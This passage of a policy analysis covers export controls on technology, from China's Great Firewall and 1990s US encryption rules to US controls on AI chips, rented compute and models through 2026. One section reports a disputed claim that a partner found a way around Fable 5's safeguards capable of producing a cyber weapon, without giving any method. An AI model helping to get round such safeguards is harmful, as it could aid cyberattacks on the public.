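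Beijing managed to control the internet, though Clinton had assumed that the network was too decentralised for that. Traffic between China and the rest of the world passes through a small number of gateways, where a system of filters known as the Great Firewall cuts off connections to forbidden sites. Within China, the government holds companies responsible for what their users publish, and it can punish them through their offices, licences and managers. Private firms therefore employ large numbers of censors at their own expense.

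An experiment suggests that filtering also works because many people don't try to get round it. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free tools for reaching the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not create demand for foreign news. Nearly half the students never used the tools, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. When Chen and Yang temporarily encouraged students to read foreign news, many kept reading it afterwards, and their political views changed considerably, which is the effect Clinton expected the information to have.

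American officials who hope to export their country's values along with its AI may be disappointed, because a government can import the technology and still decide how people use it.

### Did the firewall help Chinese companies?

In 1997 the Clinton administration foresaw that rules on content could work as trade barriers, and it wanted agreements against them. At the WTO it got a promise only about tariffs, which China could keep while blocking Google entirely. The United States formally asked China to explain its blocking in 2011. In 2016 the US Trade Representative listed the filtering as a trade barrier for the first time, noting that China blocked eight of the world's 25 most visited sites.

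Chinese firms won some important contests against foreign rivals that Beijing had not blocked. By 2003 eBay had paid about $180 million for China's leading auction site. Alibaba then launched Taobao, which charged sellers nothing, and eBay closed its Chinese site at the end of 2006. Uber lost about $1 billion a year in China before it sold its business there to its local rival, Didi, in 2016. Yet the firewall sometimes hurt even unblocked companies. When eBay moved its Chinese site onto computers in the United States, every page had to pass through the firewall's filters, which slowed the site.

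In March 2010, Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results and redirected users to its Hong Kong site, which China's filters disrupted. According to the research firm Analysys, Google's share of search revenue in China fell from 35.6% in the last quarter of 2009 to 19.6% a year later, while Baidu's rose from 58.4% to 75.5%. Baidu was already well ahead before the filters weakened its only serious competitor.

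The effect was probably largest in social media and video, where each service becomes more useful as more people join. China blocked YouTube, Facebook and Twitter in 2009, and Sina launched Weibo, a service much like Twitter, that August. Nobody can say whether Weibo would have beaten Twitter without the block, but in India, which has a similar population and an open internet, American companies lead in search, messaging and online video.

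India also shows that blocking a foreign company does not automatically help local ones. It banned TikTok in June 2020, when the app had about 200 million Indian users. Several Indian apps grew quickly at first, but Instagram and YouTube added short videos and took most of the audience. China's barriers were much broader, and dozens of Chinese firms competed fiercely behind them.

Protection hurt other Chinese businesses. Yanfeng Zheng and Qinyu Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the Great Firewall*, studied patents and found that after Google left China, inventors there drew on a narrower range of knowledge and produced less valuable inventions.

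The evidence therefore supports the trade view's warning that a protected market can produce strong rivals, most notably ByteDance. But these companies grew up using American processors and routers, and with American money, including the $1 billion Yahoo put into Alibaba in 2005. An American chip embargo also gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, but it denies them foreign tools, which makes it harder to build an industry.

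### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key, and anyone without the key must find or guess it to read the message. Governments and armies had most of the expertise until the 1970s, when academics began to publish strong methods. The US government kept encryption software on the US Munitions List, which later also included communications satellites. A State Department official cited in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) explained that wider use of encryption abroad would help foreign intelligence targets hide their activities.

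The government did not ban all exports. From 1992 it quickly approved ordinary commercial software if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

Suppose that a computer tests a billion keys a second and on average finds the right one halfway through the list.

| Key length | Possible keys | Average time to find the key |
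|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 9 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 5.4 × 10²¹ years |

A billion such computers would still need about 5.4 trillion years to find the 128-bit key, hundreds of times the age of the universe. Users hardly notice the difference between 40 bits and 128. Intelligence agencies could not keep up by buying more computers, so they cared a great deal about the limit.

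A 40-bit key was too short to be secure even against the computers of the 1990s. Netscape offered North American customers a browser with 128-bit keys and everyone else an export version with 40-bit keys. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used spare computers to break a message from the export version in eight days. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

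### Bernstein's lawsuit

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence even for the academic paper describing it. He sued in February 1995, and that June officials said that the paper didn't need a licence but the computer code still did. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. Later that year she ruled that the licensing system was unconstitutional.

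Before the second ruling, on 15 November 1996, Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. His memorandum that day cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the importance of the market to the American economy (Clinton 1996, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). Commerce still required licences for every destination except Canada, and encryption designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List (Federal Register 1996).

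Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a system in which someone keeps a spare key that the authorities can demand. The administration also promoted key recovery in its 1997 framework for internet commerce, which called strong encryption "a double-edged sword". Foreign customers had little reason to buy American encryption products if the US government might be able to get the keys.

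The rules also let anyone send a printed book of encryption code abroad, but required a licence to send the same code on a floppy disk or post it on a website that foreigners could reach. Supporters of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program, therefore printed its code in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the pages.

In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It objected that officials had "boundless discretion" to refuse a licence and that applicants could not challenge a final refusal in court. The court withdrew this opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, though people often cite it as establishing that code is speech. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 Bernstein lost because he no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's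 *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. However, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

An AI company that wanted to publish its model weights could try the same argument, but it would have a harder case. The Ninth Circuit panel stressed that people write source code for other people to read and use it to express ideas, but nobody can read a trillion model weights that way.

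### Washington gives up

Foreign competition weakened the case for export controls. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Lance Hoffman and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Software companies were also lobbying hard, and many members of Congress supported bills to relax the rules.

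The Commerce Department relented on 14 January 2000 and loosened its controls on encryption exports. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to individuals and businesses abroad, and to sell retail products to foreign governments. Companies still had to submit most products for a technical review first, and they still could not export to embargoed countries. In October a further rule dropped the distinction between government and private buyers for the European Union and eight other countries.

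*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad. For several years, most foreigners who used an American browser had encryption that an intelligence agency could break. How much useful intelligence this produced is still secret. Little of it is likely to have come from competent foreign armies, which could write their own software or use PGP, so the controls mainly affected people who used whatever came with their computer.

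The committee also found that the controls made strong encryption less available inside the United States, because companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product. It had little confidence in any estimate of lost sales but suggested a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year. That amount looks small given the industry's later growth, and American companies went on to dominate the software market anyway. The controls ended before they could do the kind of damage satellite makers complained of.

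Liberalisation deprived the National Security Agency of an easy method of surveillance, but the agency could still pay for harder ones. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme that spent about $250 million a year on weakening commercial encryption or finding ways round it.

### The export ciphers return

Many web servers continued to support the weak ciphers after the policy ended, for the sake of old foreign browsers, and administrators forgot they were there. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could trick both ends into using export-grade encryption and then break it, even though both ends supported much stronger encryption. The researchers found that more than a third of web servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the one for the National Security Agency's public website.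 Logjam, a similar flaw announced two months later, affected about 8% of the million most popular secure sites.

Software makers soon released fixes, and no large attack using either flaw has become public. But a rule aimed at foreigners was still putting Americans at risk 15 years after Washington had abandoned it.

This does not carry over to every export control on AI. A chip that Nvidia slows down for the Chinese market creates no security hole in anyone else's data centre, and it will wear out. A hidden off switch in every exported chip would be much more like an export cipher, because a criminal or a foreign government might learn to use it.

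### Why a chip is harder to copy than a cipher

Supporters of the trade view think today's AI controls repeat the mistake of the encryption controls. Washington restricted a useful civilian technology, foreign suppliers appeared, and the restriction collapsed. Supporters of the strategic-weapon view can answer that encryption was nearly the worst possible candidate for control because it required no scarce input that a few suppliers could withhold. A programmer needed only a published method and an ordinary computer.

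Training a frontier model is very different. Suppose that someone tried to carry out 10²⁶ operations on a gaming graphics card that can do 10¹⁴ a second and manages 40% of that in practice:

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹² seconds

That is about 79,000 years. Methods for training a model can leak as easily as an encryption algorithm and still be of little use to someone without thousands of chips.

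Limits on chips have a much weaker effect than limits on encryption keys. Removing 88 bits from a key turned breaking it from an impossible job into a few minutes' work. Halving a chip's speed only doubles the time a developer needs, and the developer can make up for that by buying twice as many chips. Chip limits therefore mostly affect how long a model takes to build and how much it costs.

Once a developer publishes the weights, AI becomes much more like encryption. Even then, hardware matters more than it did for PGP, which ran on home computers in 1991. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, so running a trillion-weight model would take eight, costing about $216,000. That cost would stop most hobbyists but not a foreign army or a well-funded criminal group, and developers keep finding ways to make capable models smaller.

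A model whose weights stay secret is easier to control than encryption was, because its owner can refuse to serve foreign customers. The US government's 2026 order restricting foreign access to two AI models depended on that ability. The government could not have enforced such an order for PGP, because people around the world already had it on their own computers.

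## How has the United States moved between the two approaches?

American policy has gone back and forth between the strategic-weapon view and the trade view since 2022, and most of the reversals came after January 2025. In January 2026, for example, the administration began licensing sales of powerful AI chips to China, and in June it restricted foreign access to two AI models.

| Date | Decision | Layer | View it mostly expressed |
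|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines for China | Chips | Strategic-weapon view |
| January 2025 | Limits on chips for most countries, licences for model weights | Chips and models | Strategic-weapon view |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | Chips | Strategic-weapon view |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the January limits | Chips and models | Trade view |
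| July 2025 | Promise of licences for the H20 | Chips | Trade view |
| December 2025 | Approval of H200 sales to China | Chips | Trade view |
| June 2026 | Order cutting foreigners off from two models, lifted after 18 days | Models | Strategic-weapon view |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Rented compute | Strategic-weapon view |

### The controls of October 2022

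In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals was no longer enough. In technologies such as advanced chips, he said, the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". On 7 October the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued rules to put this into practice.

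The rules covered advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make the most advanced chips. The government justified the rules by saying that China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces and monitor its citizens. The rules applied the strategic-weapon view to one rival, while most other countries could still buy what they liked. Officials called this approach a "small yard, high fence".

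Nvidia soon designed chips to get round the limits. The first rules caught a chip only if it calculated fast and also exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections that calculated about as fast as before. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and relied mainly on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

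Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The H200 has the same processor with more memory, so its TPP is the same. The new rules restricted every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more and some weaker ones. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400. It was slow at training models but had very fast memory, which made it good at running them.

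### Rationing chips worldwide

If controls cover only one country, buyers elsewhere might still resell or rent chips to it. On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration announced the Framework for AI Diffusion, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes three groups of countries.

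| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, Japan, Germany, Taiwan | No limit |
| Most of the world | India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland | About 50,000 H100s, or the equivalent, per country through 2027 |
| Countries under an American arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran | Officials would normally refuse |

Small buyers in the middle group could get up to 1,699 H100s without drawing on their country's allowance. A company there that met strict security conditions could get about 320,000 by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could build in the middle group too, but had to keep at least half their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

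The government set the allowance in TPP, so the allowance would have covered fewer chips as chips became more powerful. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s had the same TPP as about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s.

CSIS says the aim was to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule put at 10²⁶ training operations. The cap was too loose to ensure this. Running at 40% of their top speed, 50,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days, so a country that put its whole allowance into one project could have trained a model of that size. The cap would have made such a run harder and kept much larger ones out of reach.

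The framework also put model weights on the control list for the first time. Exporting the weights of a model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations would have required a licence. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that open-weight models were exempt. CSIS thought this would push middle-group countries towards open-weight AI, where China was the most prolific contributor. It also expected some of them to build a modest AI stack of their own, so that their ambitions would not depend on Washington's goodwill.

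The framework was close to the strategy of control that Winter-Levy had described a few months earlier. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the new Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) quotes the administration as saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. Commerce also complained that giving dozens of friendly countries second-tier status insulted them.

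President Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day and announced large AI deals in the Gulf the same week. But when Commerce announced it was withdrawing the framework, it also tightened other controls. It warned companies that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world could break American law.

### Chips for magnets

In April 2025, a month before it withdrew the framework, the same administration tightened the controls on China. It told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence because the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use.

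The United States and China were in a trade war at the time. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145%, and China began requiring licences to export seven rare earth metals and the magnets made from them. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, and car factories and arms makers cannot easily do without them. At the end of May the United States restricted exports of chip-design software to China. It lifted those restrictions in early July, after the two sides agreed in London that China would release more magnets. On 14 July Nvidia said the US government had promised it licences for the H20.

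Two cabinet members connected the H20 to these talks. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the H20 controls "a negotiating chip". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the H20 was part of the deal over magnets. He also made a blunt version of the usual lock-in argument, saying the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

Trading away a security control can make sense. Fighter jets need rare-earth magnets, so the United States may have gained more security from the magnets than it lost by selling a weakened chip. But such a trade also shows the other side that controls are negotiable, which gives it a reason to create some of its own to trade. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. China replied in October with much broader rare-earth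 controls. At the end of that month Trump and Xi agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

### A share of the revenue

In August 2025 the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of certain AI chips to China. Nvidia's chip covered by the deal was the H20, which Trump called "obsolete". He said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down.

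The deal's legal basis was weak. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most of these controls, forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. The deal also raised little money, because the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20.

On 8 December Trump went further, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25% cut. Measured by TPP, the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20, which had needed an export licence since April on security grounds. Trump said the sales would support American jobs, and he excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

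BIS set the terms in January 2026. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in China, reports that a chip qualified for individual review if its TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller had to rule out military use and have the chips tested by a third party, and its sales to China could not exceed half of its sales to American customers. The government collected its 25% as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States, which was legally simpler than the H20 arrangement because the Constitution allows taxes on imports.

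Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy objected that BIS would struggle to verify who was using the chips in China and for what. The tariff creates a different problem, because the government takes a quarter of the price and so earns more when it approves more sales, even though the licensing system exists to refuse the dangerous ones.

Two months later BIS nearly brought back worldwide licensing. News organisations reported on 5 March 2026 that it had drafted a rule whose requirements depended on the size of each purchase. According to Fudan University's account, buyers of fewer than 1,000 GB300s would probably have been exempt from individual licences only if they met strict conditions, including detailed checks on their ownership and funding. Larger buyers would have needed US government approval before anyone could apply for a licence. For projects with more than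 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the recipient would have had to invest in American AI. An unnamed White House official told reporters that the draft "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls". The administration withdrew it on 13 March, and three days later Commerce announced that the American AI Exports Program would take proposals.

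### The order of 12 June 2026

The next restriction covered models. In June Anthropic had two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes Fable 5 as essentially Mythos with safeguards for public use, and only selected organisations could use Mythos. Anthropic had shown Fable 5 to the government before releasing it. An executive order of 2 June had just set up a voluntary system for such previews and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

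At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce giving it 90 minutes to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States, except permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the models were. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public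 models could find. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic in an open letter.

A government that saw AI as a weapon would want the power to do this, but it would presumably use that power on every model with the same abilities. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict similar models. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Both facts made the order look more like a punishment. Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, so the order mostly affected people in friendly countries, although it could also have stopped Chinese users who disguised their location.

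### Is answering a prompt an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, and the government does not have to publish it or ask for comments. Commerce had already used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a section of the 2018 act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Nobody had used these grounds before to require licences for every foreigner.

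Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, so whether the order was lawful depends heavily on what a user of Fable 5 receives. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case of technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. A control on weights would reach only some of Anthropic's foreign employees.
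- **The answers.** The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Code for breaking into a computer might qualify. A recipe for soup would not, and Commerce's letter named whole models without saying which controlled items their answers would help to make.
- **Any access at all.** This comes closest to what the letter ordered, and it is the hardest to defend.

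BIS had made the last of these difficult through advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that using software over a network is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to such use. The bill would have had little purpose if Commerce already had that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the government would reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access may therefore give away some of the technology. The essay responds that ordinary programs reach customers as object code, which machines can run but people can't easily read. The rules on deemed exports leave object code out, even though someone can reconstruct the original source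 code from it with a lot of effort.

The comparison is legally sound, but it understates the problem. Anthropic says Chinese developers have already used distillation to copy abilities from its models, so the risk is more than theoretical. However, a rule against distillation would address customers who send millions of questions, while the June order banned even a single question.

On 23 June Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government began easing the restrictions before the case could settle the question. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, as HSF Kramer confirms. Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's statement from the same day, which said that the company had received notice and would begin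 restoring access on 1 July.

According to the Atlantic Council's account of Lutnick's letter, Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The letter also said that only approved American organisations would use Mythos 5. Lutnick said publicly that the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, which may have been enough after what had happened to Anthropic.

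### The Megaspeed investigation

While officials argued about answers from models, some Chinese companies were using American chips in other countries' data centres, which was generally legal. It was illegal to secretly send restricted chips on to China, and in 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had broken the export rules.

Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases vary. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts them at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 processors. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals. If all 136,000 processors were H100s, Megaspeed bought nearly three times the allowance that the Biden framework would have given all of Singapore.

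In a joint statement in November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed that same month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) had found no reports of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by 11 November.

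Nvidia may have had some influence over the investigation. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reports that Commerce investigators had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, after the company's lawyer called him. Commerce has not said who gave that instruction. It does not prove that anyone protected Nvidia, since an official might want one person to handle contact with a company that is also negotiating over licences. But Nvidia had direct access to Kessler while his bureau was investigating one of Nvidia's large customers and deciding what Nvidia could sell to China.

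The two departments defend their record by pointing to 17 people charged in six other smuggling investigations. Those cases involve billions of dollars' worth of chips, which suggests that the government can catch smugglers but also that smuggling has been extensive.

### The November rule

On 16 November, the day of the joint statement, Commerce released its rule on remote access. The rule took effect three days later without the usual prior public comment. Commerce said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

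The main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows the data centre will rent a large amount of compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also covers such companies' foreign subsidiaries. Data centre operators that already have the chips need a licence before they take on these customers, and operators that were already serving them have 90 days to get one. Officials review each application individually. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

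"A large amount" means a total of more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 TPP each. Running at 40% of full speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to carry out 10²⁶ operations, so the limit applies even to customers far too small to train a frontier model.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count as a single data centre if their operators have networked them to share work. A Chinese company might still be able to rent 700 chips in each of many unconnected buildings. This would be a poor way to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training, but it might work for answering customers' questions.

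The rule avoids the legal problem of the June order. BIS said in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power is not an export, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. The new rule applies to the physical chip and makes permission to ship or transfer it depend on who will use it over the network, so it does not fully reverse that position. Morrison Foerster still calls some of the rule's claims contestable, especially those about past deployments.

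A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Lutnick judged the risk of diversion to be higher than normal. American companies that file monthly reports are exempt from this requirement but not from the main one, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent a large number of chips to ByteDance.

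The rule also affects chip factories. In 2024 researchers found silicon made by TSMC in one of Huawei's AI processors, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. Another company had placed the order. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that factories must treat any advanced logic chip as a restricted AI chip unless they have evidence that it is something else. They can show that the designer is on an approved list, or that a trusted packaging company has confirmed that the chip has too few transistors. The November rule leaves fewer of these options to designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. This should make it harder to set up a front company there, but will probably also slow honest designers of ordinary chips.

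Finally, the rule formally cancelled the Biden framework, along with the control list's entry for model weights. That entry was the only published control on exporting a model's weights, and Commerce deleted it five months after calling two models too dangerous for any foreigner to use.

### Who gets which layer?

The Trump administration has treated AI as both a strategic weapon and an export good at the same time, often applying different views to different layers of the AI stack. In June 2026, a Chinese company could apply to buy Nvidia H200 chips, while a Canadian could not use the AI model Fable 5. One rationale is that a chip helps its owner only after months of work, whereas an answer from a model that is good at hacking could help an attacker the same day.

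The treatment of rented chips is harder to explain this way. A Chinese company with a licence can import H200s and use them in private. If it rents the same chips in Malaysia, the data centre's operator can watch for large training runs and cut off the company's access. Yet renting has also required a licence since November. One justification is that data centres abroad also have Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies cannot import. Another is that direct sales are subject to a tariff and a cap, and renting avoided both before November.

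The United States has sometimes acted on both views on the same day. On 16 November, Commerce approved the first 33 groups of companies for its export programme and released the new restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states both aims in one sentence, promising to promote "the global adoption of American technology" and to keep sensitive technology from threatening the United States. The administration let Nvidia sell H200s to China and cut its allies off from Fable 5, so it did not reconcile the two views by selling to friends and restricting rivals.

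Officials made all of these changes through letters, licences and rules that did not need a vote in Congress, so they or their successors can reverse them just as quickly. Rozenshtein argued in June that if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to set standards for when it may do so. The November rule is provisional, and Commerce is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027.

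## Have chip controls held China back or pushed it to self-reliance?

American policy has changed so often since 2022 that nobody can measure the effect of one fixed set of controls. Supporters of the strategic-weapon view point to Huawei's weak chips, while supporters of the trade view point to strong Chinese models and Huawei's rising sales. Both can be right, because they are talking about different things. Analysts can estimate how much compute China has, how good its own chips are and how close its models come to the frontier. But they can't observe how all three would look if Washington had never imposed controls, which is the comparison that matters most for policy.

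### Counting China's compute

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, which understates how useful it is for running models.

In April 2026, Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that Chinese companies had access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The 2.8 million figure is about 14% of what the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide.

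| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

In a companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, his colleague Corvino separately estimated how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also got 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but Corvino admits to a lot of guesswork, so the match may be partly luck.

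Other estimates of smuggling are higher. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the compute inside China. Known cases add up to nearly 300,000, and the rest of the estimate depends heavily on a guess that investigators and journalists discover about a quarter of the trade.

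*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, and that public trade statistics for 2026 alone show at least about $11 billion worth. 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100s, if each draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling.

Renting is the largest source and the least understood. In August 2026 the Commerce Department was still trying to find out how much Chinese companies rented (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). Zakaria doubts Chinese companies can use distant chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems wrong, since chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other. Chinese rules against sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

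Slightly more than half of Zakaria's total was smuggled or rented, so the record up to late 2026 is better evidence about leaky controls than about strict ones. The November rule on remote access may already be reducing the leaks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

### Huawei's chips

Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, when Nvidia will make about 5.9 million. The gap is much wider in compute, where Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

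Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend at 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. Nvidia's lead is smaller per dollar, at about 3.4 times, assuming the Ascend costs $20,000 and the B300 costs $40,000. The two chips are level on memory speed per dollar, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for answering users' questions.

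The main reason for the difference is manufacturing. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy EUV machines, and it fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC. It is also slower than TSMC. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC needs about three for a similar process.

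Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips, up to 8,192 in its newest system. This works only if the software can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

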